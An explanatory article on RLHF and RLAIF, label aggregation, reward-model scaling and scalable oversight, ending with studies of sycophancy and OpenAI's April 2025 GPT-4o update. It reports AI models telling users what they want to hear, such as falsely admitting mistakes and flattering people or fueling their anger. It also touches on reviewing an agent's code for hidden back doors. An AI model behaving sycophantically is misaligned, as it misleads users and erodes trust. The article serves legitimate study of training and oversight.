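# Human Reviewers and AI Capability in Feedback-Based Training

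## How people and AI systems give feedback in training

In feedback-based training, developers train an AI model on judgments of its outputs. This stage follows a much longer one in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Learning to predict text gives the model grammar, facts and some ability to reason. But continuing a web page is a different task from answering a question helpfully and safely, and a model trained only on prediction will often make up facts or ignore what the user asked. Training on judgments pushes it towards helpful and safe answers. In the early systems, people gave all of these judgments. AI systems now give many of them, though the leading developers do not publish the proportions.

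Developers call a model aligned when it acts as people intend it to. Using a larger share of human judgments in training may or may not make a model better aligned, depending largely on how the training procedure uses each judgment.

### From a comparison to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgments train a reward model, whose scores then train the main model. The method is older than today's chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compared pairs of short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and the agent had to learn what the overseer wanted from as few comparisons as possible. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text. The best-known account of the full procedure is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and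 colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

The OpenAI team first used a screening test to pick about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model was the base policy, the starting point for further training. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here are words.

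Next, a person compares two answers the model has produced to the same prompt and records which is better. Each recorded preference is a label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political offices change hands, and suggests checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

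Feedback-based training uses comparisons rather than marks out of ten or model answers mostly because judging is easier than writing, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many people who could not write a good proof or poem can say which of two is better. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer need not be correct. If both answers are wrong, the label records only which was less bad.

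Reading a long prompt takes time, so developers usually collect more than one comparison per reading. The 2019 work showed people four answers and asked for the best. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

The labels then train the reward model. This is normally a language model whose last layer, the part that predicts words, the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. To connect numbers to preferences they use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

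P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula says that a person will prefer the Ramaphosa answer about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would make it 95%, and equal scores would make it 50%.

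Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair, the reward model incurs a loss of −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose Ramaphosa and 1.31 if the person chose Zuma, so an unexpected label changes the scores more than an expected one. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so scores of 12 and 11 would fit the label exactly as well as 2 and 1. Each answer gets a single score, and Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, that this score has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and format all at once, along with the reviewer's culture and any effect the screen layout had on the reviewer's choice.

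In the last step, the main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person takes part, and the roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used in this step had no human labels. So even in RLHF, the main model learns from the reward model's estimates of human judgments, never directly from the judgments themselves.

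That guess will be wrong in places, and a model that trains for high scores and nothing else may drift into exactly those places. Developers therefore charge it for moving. The objective, in the form that Liu and colleagues give, is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that π gives to it, E is the average over prompts and answers, and π₀ is the base policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of log(π / π₀) over the answers the new model gives, so it is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the new model often gives answers that the base policy would rarely give. The number β sets how strongly the new model is penalized for differing from the base policy. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems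 still used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

This objective has an exact solution, which shows what the penalty does. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Training reweights the base policy's answers by score. If the base policy gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the ideal trained model gives the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. An answer that the base policy would never give still has zero probability after training, whatever its score, but a rare answer can become common if β is small enough.

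Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the main model to the comparisons in a single stage. DPO still learns from labels, and most of what follows applies to it too.

### Replacing the human judgment

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps nearly all of this process, but an AI model gives the label instead of a person. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train an assistant that would not help with harmful requests, and to do so without asking people to label any answer as harmful.

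The researchers gave an AI reviewer each comparison as a multiple-choice question, along with the conversation, two candidate answers marked A and B, and one written principle. They used the probabilities it assigned to the two letters as the label, such as 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A human reviewer in the simplest set-up would have recorded only "A", so an AI label can carry some information about how close the call was. As in RLHF, the researchers then fitted a reward model to the labels and trained the main model on its scores.

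Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and called the set a constitution, which gave the method its name. They drew one principle at random for each comparison. One was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers also used the constitution before reinforcement learning. A model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request. It then criticized its answer using a principle and rewrote it, and repeated this several times. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers and used it as the base policy for reinforcement learning.

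The reward model still learned from people, with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness mixed with 182,831 AI comparisons about harm. For harm, people supplied written principles instead of labels. Bai and colleagues saw two advantages in this besides saving labor. Anyone can read a page of principles, but tens of thousands of labels are too many to read and summarize. A developer who wants different behavior can also rewrite a sentence and generate the labels again without hiring anyone.

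The contrast with RLHF is easy to exaggerate, because human reviewers also work from written rules. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors pages of guidance on ranking answers. They were to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A few researchers made that decision, and it affected every label. With a constitution, an AI applies the rules to each case instead of a person. A person who meets a case the rules don't cover can use ordinary judgment or complain to whoever wrote them. In RLAIF, the AI reviewer interprets such a case however it happens to, and repeats that interpretation every time the case comes up.

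Training practice has changed since 2022. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier constitution for Claude models, a list of standalone principles, with a long document that explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants. Claude models use the new constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, both of which can be used to train later models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic wrote that most of its alignment training at the time of Claude 4 had used ordinary chat-based RLHF data, and that it now also trains on documents about the constitution and in varied simulated environments.

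Another development is the rubric, a checklist written for a single prompt. An AI reviewer grades each answer against it. For a request to suggest five museum artifacts, the rubric might require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture. A language model usually writes the rubric too, so people may contribute only the instructions for writing rubrics.

### Four ways to add human oversight

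Given all this, a proposal to add more human oversight could mean several things, and they do different work.

A developer can have people label more items, which trains the reward model on more kinds of request so that it has to extrapolate less. Or the developer can collect several labels on each item, which helps when individual reviewers make mistakes or have unusual preferences. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports the number of questions in its data separately from the number of ratings on each question.

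Developers can also improve review by using specialists instead of general contractors, or by giving the same reviewers more time per item. Better review is hard to arrange quickly. According to Lambert, developers have to book reviewers for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. It is also limited because some tasks are beyond any single expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) tries to work around that limit with labels that only mark an answer as wrong, on the idea that a specialist can often rule out an answer without being able to identify the right one.

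Finally, people can check at more stages. In the InstructGPT project, they wrote prompts and example answers, ranked outputs, and judged the finished model. They can also write or amend the constitution. After training, they can carry out human selection, approving or rejecting the model's proposed actions before it takes them. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in businesses, treats this supervision as a cost to budget for, and points to research on the difference between a person with a meaningful say and one who is only nominally present. This approval screens the model's actions but doesn't change the model unless the developer uses the decisions as training labels.

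Lambert puts the price of a human label in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. If an ordinary reviewer's label is $1 and a specialist's is $10, an extra $30,000 of human oversight could buy one ordinary label on each of 30,000 items, three on each of 10,000, or one specialist label on each of 3,000. Which option improves the model depends on what was wrong with the earlier labels. If reviewers could not follow the answers, the first two options are unlikely to help much.

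### Three ways to scale AI, and why there is a trade-off

"Scaling AI" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a stronger AI reviewer that gives labels in a person's place, a stronger assistant for a human reviewer who still makes the final judgment, or a stronger model under training, whose outputs somebody then has to judge.

This kind of assistance is called amplified or scalable oversight. An assistant might point out flaws in an answer, or two AI systems might argue opposite sides before a human judge. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), the assistant is a model that follows a conversation between a person and a possibly misaligned AI system and privately advises the person. Assistance improves each human label if it works, whereas a working AI reviewer makes each label cheaper. Lambert puts the price of an AI label at less than one cent, at most a hundredth of the price of a human label. He expects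 the gap to widen because human labor costs roughly the same from year to year while AI models improve and their prices fall.

A stronger model under training, however, makes reviewing harder, because it produces more answers, they are longer, and their mistakes are harder to see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that once people can no longer evaluate the outputs well, training may reward answers that only look good. For example, if 60% of reviewers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the scores that best fit their labels under the Bradley-Terry formula put the wrong answer about 0.4 points ahead. The main model then trains towards the wrong answer.

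These three kinds of scaling tend to happen together, because an advance that gives a developer a stronger model to train usually also provides a stronger reviewer and a stronger assistant. Which effect is larger is not obvious. Bai and colleagues named two conditions under which AI supervision could keep up. The supervisor's capability has to grow in proportion to that of the model it supervises, and the supervisor has to stay aligned. Human reviewers plainly fail the first condition in the long run, at least without assistance. It is uncertain whether AI reviewers will meet the second.

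Choosing between human and AI reviewers involves a trade-off because both make mistakes, human labels cost money, and AI reviewers may not be aligned with our aims. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but tend to be wrong in the same direction. This seems a fair description for outputs that people can judge. It fits less well when a model's wrong answers persuade most of the reviewers, as in the 60% example, because the human labels are then biased too.

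## What extra reviewers and extra labels can correct

Collecting three labels on an item instead of one helps correct random errors. If one reviewer misreads the question or clicks the wrong button, the other two can outvote the mistake. But when several reviewers make the same mistake, perhaps because a confident wrong answer convinced them all, a vote only makes the mistake look more certain. The benefit of extra reviewers therefore depends on how much of the error is random.

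### Majority votes

The mathematics of independent votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is correct, and that each reviewer picks it with probability p, however the others vote. With an odd number n of reviewers, the majority is right with probability

M(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

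where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k reviewers are right. Take three reviewers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 34.3% of items and exactly two on 44.1%, so the majority is right on about 78%. Five reviewers reach 84% and eleven reach 92%. With enough of them the majority is almost never wrong.

The theorem also implies that adding reviewers makes a majority vote less accurate when each reviewer is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that people who learn they are usually wrong can reverse their answers. But they have to know which answers to reverse, and perhaps nobody does when the mistakes in an AI system's output are subtle.

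Independence is harder to achieve than competence. Reviewers who never talk to each other can still vote alike, because anything that influences all of them makes their votes correlated. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's courtroom examples, an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage misleads most jurors, and a hot room distracts all of them. Reviewers of AI outputs tend to read the same guidelines, look at the same polished answer and find the same search results.

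The theorem can still fail when applied to one item at a time. The reviewers' votes may well be independent once the item and everything else that influences them all are fixed, but on a misleading item each reviewer may be right much less than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore make a weaker assumption, that easy items are at least as common as equally hard ones. For instance, items that reviewers get right 70% of the time must be at least as common as items they get right 30% of the time. Under this assumption, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below 100% unless reviewers beat chance on every item.

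A crude model shows how low the ceiling can be. Suppose all reviewers give the same verdict on a fraction c of items, that this verdict is right with probability p, and that they vote independently on the rest. The majority's accuracy is

c · p + (1 − c) · M(n, p)

For p above one half, M approaches 1 as reviewers are added, so the group's accuracy cannot exceed c · p + (1 − c). If each reviewer is 70% accurate and c = 0.4, the limit is 0.28 + 0.60, or 88%. Five reviewers reach 78% and eleven reach 83%. A thousand such reviewers would be less accurate than eleven independent ones.

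*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same problem as an effective number of reviewers. If γ is the correlation between two reviewers' votes, then n reviewers are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/γ. In the crude model γ equals c, so eleven reviewers are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited supply to 2.5. This number describes how steady the vote share is and does not translate directly into accuracy. If common influences never push the group below chance, correlation only slows the majority's convergence on the right answer as reviewers are added. If they sometimes do, adding reviewers cannot correct the items where that happens.

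In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study of fact-checking, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, with 5.5 ratings per item on average. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority vote of five raters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time.

The comparison is only approximate. The researchers counted ties as "Inaccurate", and 5.5 ratings is an average. More importantly, items differ in difficulty, and this alone can produce the same gap. Here are four imaginary groups of reviewers, all right 75% of the time on average, with the accuracy of their majority vote:

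| How the reviewers err | 1 vote | 5 votes | 11 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 75% right on every item | 75% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Independent, 95% right on half the items and 55% on the other half | 75% | 80% | 82% | 100% |
| Same verdict on 60% of items, independent on the rest | 75% | 81% | 84% | 85% |
| Independent, 90% right on three quarters of items and 30% on the rest | 75% | 78% | 77% | 75% |

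With five votes, the last three groups all reach about 80% accuracy, close to what the study measured, but their results diverge as more votes are added. The second group would eventually get everything right, though it would need several hundred reviewers on each hard item. The fourth group gets worse after about five votes, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on the misleading items. The 80.6% figure alone is not enough to tell which group real raters resemble, but a developer could find out fairly cheaply by collecting dozens of votes on a small sample of items with known answers.

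### More labels for the reward model

Random error can also average out across items, even when each item is labeled only once. The reward model is fitted to all the labels together, so one reviewer's mistake on one item has little effect on it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made some of the early measurements of how extra labels affect reward models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of experiments they wanted to run, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human reviewers. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over the same comparisons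 gave no better result than one, while a single pass over four times as many did substantially better.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of label count. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found one in a similar set-up, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the human role and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tuned how hard to optimize against each reward model and recorded the best true score they could reach, "true" meaning the score from the large model. With M comparisons, the improvement over the base policy followed

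improvement ≈ a + b · √(log M)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This grows very slowly. Under the formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons gains about 88% as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000 did, and it takes 90,000 extra labels instead of 9,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in the main experiment, so the exact shape is less certain than the slowness. Growth in proportion to M, or to its square root, fitted much worse.

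The reason is that good answers are rare. If the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve, then the best of M randomly chosen answers improves roughly as √(log M), because each further step into the tail takes many more draws. Aouad and colleagues proved that in their model no training method can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } )

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, q is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows from the base policy. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so extra labels add nothing when K is small, and raising K adds nothing useful when labels are few.

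Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the choice the large model would have made without noise. They found the same slow growth, with a slightly looser fit. This is good evidence that random mistakes don't stop a reward model from learning. In both experiments, though, the stand-in's scores define what a good answer is, so the labels cannot be systematically wrong, and neither experiment tests the effect of mistakes that reviewers share.

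In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used judgments from real people at a much larger scale. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons, built from users' votes on answers at StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The models kept getting better at spotting answers with planted errors and well-written but irrelevant answers. On questions with a checkable answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones did. Tests of subjective preference showed no trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these tests give higher scores to particular styles, such as longer answers, while their models became more neutral about style as they grew.

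Where the labels came from also mattered. A reward model trained on 800,000 comparisons from StackExchange scored 84.4% on a standard test, while models trained on the same number from Reddit and Quora scored 77.0% and 69.0%, respectively.

Only part of a reward model's improvement carries over to the main model. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that more reward-model data helped when the reward model only had to pick the best of several finished answers. They also found that adding varied prompts helped more than adding answers to the same prompts. When they trained the main model against a reward model, performance rose early and then nearly flattened, even though the reward-model scores kept climbing.

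All of these results depend on which comparisons people get to see. Developers usually collect all their labels on answers from the base policy, then train. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 prompts, so that each new label concerned answers from the current policy. They also used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the usual one with 200,000. They extrapolate to a thousandfold advantage at a million labels, but a reward model again simulated the human choices. Even the tenfold result suggests that the number of labels is a poor measure of how much human judgment has gone into a model.

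### Cheap labels and good ones

With a fixed budget, buying more labels usually means buying worse ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on language tasks with two possible answers. They priced good labels, taken from the dataset's answer key, at $1 each, and cheap labels, produced by a half-billion-parameter language model that made frequent mistakes, at $0.10 each. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on cheap labels and then on good ones, and varied how they split the budget between the two.

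With $64 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels. Between $256 and $512, a mixture did best. From $1,024 upwards, it was best to buy only good labels. Cheap labels teach the model a lot at first, since they are right more often than wrong. After enough of them the model has learned most of what they can teach, and the next dollar does more if it buys good labels. Below $64 a developer cannot afford enough labels of any sort to reach that point. On average over three of the tasks, the best results at each budget were:

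| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

The shares are percentages of the number of labels, not of the money spent. With a budget of $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones, which splits the money about evenly. With $1,025, the cheap labels took only about 4% of the budget, so this row agrees fairly well with the rule of buying only good labels.

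Using the labels better also helped. With a $65 budget, adding two worked examples to each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, most of the gain from quadrupling the budget. With a $257 budget, using the good labels on the items where the model was least certain gave 79% accuracy instead of 77%, a difference within the margin of error.

Ordinary and specialist human labels, at about $1 and $10, have the same ten-to-one price ratio as the cheap and good labels in Mallen and Belrose's study. At those prices, their results would favor buying only good labels once the budget reaches about $10,000, a small sum for a large developer. Applying that figure directly would be rash, because their tasks were simple, the model already knew much of what it needed, and they did not test the very high reliability (above 99%) that safety work may require. Their cheap labels also came from a single small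 model, which presumably repeats its mistakes on similar items. If ordinary people's mistakes are more random, their labels would be a better buy than the study's cheap labels were.

Larger models may need fewer good labels. In a further experiment on exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this evidence weak because GPT-4o mini differed from the other models in several ways besides size. If larger models do need fewer labels, a developer with a stronger model can afford to spend more on each one.

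### The price of a reviewer's time

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) makes a more general argument for collecting fewer labels and spending more human time on each. Shlegeris considers an AI system that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person could understand after a long enough investigation. He thinks this case is more important than the one that people worried about supervising advanced AI often imagine, in which no human could ever understand the actions. The developer of such a system has to decide how much human time to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a problem reviewers can catch. On this view, an oversight method is good if it gives more accurate judgments for the same amount of human time.

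Suppose an AI agent submits a change to a large piece of software. The reviewer needs to judge how good the change is and whether it hides a security hole, but does not need to know the best possible change. An hour might be enough to find an ordinary bug, while finding a hidden back door might take a week. No AI developer will spend a week on each of 100,000 changes, but one might do so for a few hundred if the model learns enough from each label. Shlegeris therefore regards sample efficiency, the amount a model learns per label, as a crucial unknown. If it rises with model size, the best plan may be to collect far fewer labels than developers do now and spend far more time reviewing for each.

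The argument relies on people being able to understand the action given enough time. Shlegeris accepts that this fails for arbitrarily subtle actions, where being unable to afford the review is no different from being unable to do it. The claim is about early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. Shlegeris finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would go unnoticed if a project spent its whole budget on checking it, but quite plausible that a reviewer would miss it in the time normally allowed.

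Longer review can also remove some shared errors, which extra votes cannot do. If five reviewers each spend two minutes on a misleading answer, they will probably all believe it. One reviewer with an hour may find the source that disproves it. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly argue that discussion helps juries mainly by making each member more competent. More time will not help if the reviewer lacks the expertise or the evidence itself is misleading.

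The label-count results mostly support Shlegeris. When the hundred-thousandth label adds almost nothing, giving up 90% of the labels to pay ten times as much for each of the rest sacrifices fairly little, and the better labels may more than make up for it. However, Shlegeris notes that slow labels can leave AI agents waiting for approval and make continuous training less effective. Asghari and colleagues got their tenfold saving by updating the models after every small batch, which would be difficult if each label took a week. A developer may have to choose between very careful labels and the most efficient way of learning from them.

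### Disagreement about values

Items often have no correct label, although everything so far assumes that they do. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets and found that reviewers had clearly opposed preferences on 39% of the comparisons in one and 24% in the other. They then read a sample of these cases and found that the most common reason for the disagreement was length. For example, when the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, some reviewers preferred a 356-word answer and others a 53-word one. Other disagreements came from ambiguous requests or from differing views on when a model should refuse. Factual mistakes and similar errors played a part in only 14% of the sampled cases from one dataset and 24% from the other.

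Taking the majority label in such cases discards information. If 60% of reviewers prefer the short answer, the majority label is the same as if all of them had. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models trained on majority labels were about as decisive on split items as on unanimous ones. Training on every individual label did not fix this. They were better able to distinguish split items from unanimous ones with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer.

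Still, a split vote is weak evidence of differing values. Three independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time will split two to one on 63% of items through random error alone. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how people separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones, acknowledges that with three labels per post, nobody can tell a reviewer with a different threshold from one who misread. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends that developers fix the cause when disagreement comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, but record and study the disagreement when the task calls on people's own beliefs and experience.

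Some labels may reflect neither an error nor a value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that reviewers sometimes form a preference on the spot, and sometimes choose an answer without having one. Labels chosen without a preference should average out to an even split. Preferences formed on the spot are a bigger problem because the wording of the question or the order of the answers can push every reviewer the same way, and extra reviewers would then only repeat the bias.

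Where values really differ, more reviewers can still help, as more respondents help a survey, by giving a better estimate of how opinion divides, provided they resemble the people whose opinion matters. A thousand contractors with similar backgrounds may miss a view that a more varied group of a hundred would reveal. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes this comparison with surveys and asks developers to choose reviewers accordingly and to publish each person's labels separately. Even a perfect survey doesn't settle what the model should do when opinion is divided, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to work that treats the method of combining preferences as a moral choice. Outsiders can rarely examine how developers make that choice. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the makers of major models have published almost nothing since 2022 about who their reviewers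 are or how they train them.

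## Why more human approval can make a model worse

People sometimes prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with how good it is. Extra votes don't remove a preference that most reviewers share, and training makes matters worse, because the model changes to suit it. The argument that more human approval can make a model worse has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training makes a model produce more of whatever reviewers approve of.
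2. Approval differs from quality in predictable ways.
3. A stronger model finds more of those differences.
4. So more approval data can teach a model the wrong lesson more precisely.

Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear when the facts don't support it. The premise about stronger models is the weakest of the three, and the conclusion holds much better for some kinds of human feedback than for others.

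### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. As before, ideal training weights each of the base policy's answers by exp(r/β). If the base policy agrees with probability p, training changes that probability by

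p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers, m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the base policy has one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, and gives each half the time. If 60% of reviewers prefer the agreeing answer, it again scores about 0.4 points higher. Training with β = 1 then raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 60%, while training with β = 0.1 raises it to 98%, far above the share of reviewers who prefer that answer.

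Extra labels don't correct this, because they give the reward model a better estimate of reviewer preferences that are themselves mistaken. Shapira and colleagues prove their results for unlimited labels, so a shortage of data can't be the cause.

Reviewers' strong rejection of a few agreeing answers does little to stop training from increasing agreement. Suppose one agreeing answer in ten is so bad that 99% of reviewers reject it, while 60% prefer each of the other nine to a correction. The average score of the agreeing answers is then slightly below that of the corrections, and very light training reduces agreement. But training with β = 1 raises agreement to 57%, because the model stops giving the terrible answer and keeps giving the appealing ones.

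Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. This supports the first premise and also means that the same training can reduce sycophancy wherever reviewers reward corrections.

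### How much reviewers favor agreement

Much of the worry that human labels cause sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In that paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. They then used GPT-4 to describe the answers in 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, rating each pair on 23 features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But reviewers also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

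In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues had five crowd-workers compare each pair of answers, one agreeing with a misconception and one correcting it. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the correction when it came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to spot. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than an explained correction in 45% of the hardest cases. It scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, but this figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the agreeing answers were the most appealing of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no reasons.

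Newer work finds a smaller and patchier effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to three collections of human labels. The gap below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

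| Labels | Who gave them | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a project on differing values | +1.5% | −2.3% |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement also came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such labels could still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward, but they did not train models to test this. The Chatbot Arena figure is the worrying one because these users favored answers that endorsed invalid claims about right and wrong or about other people. The three collections used different prompts and answers, so the contrast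 can't be attributed to the reviewers alone.

Human labels may also not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models trained only to imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One model's largest increase on a test of opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that rewarded checkable answers and used no preference labels.

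These results are evidence against preference labels being the main cause, at least in small models. But many of the example answers were written by stronger AI models that had been through preference training themselves, so preference labels may still have had an indirect effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace such an effect. They also did not compare labels from people with labels from AI systems.

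### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product involved feedback from users, whose aims differ from those of paid reviewers. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

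OpenAI trained the model on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

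Giving more weight to human approval can make a model worse even if no one removes a safeguard. In a hypothetical example, a flattering answer loses one point on the primary signal and gains three on the thumbs signal, and the two signals' weights add up to 100%. Training discourages flattery while the thumbs signal has less than 25% of the weight but rewards it above that level, even though the primary signal is as accurate as before.

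OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer information, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the thumbs ratings. So the episode is good evidence that approval from users can contribute to sycophancy, but we can't tell from it how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused.

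Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of users compared it with the existing version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model and judge its behavior, said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

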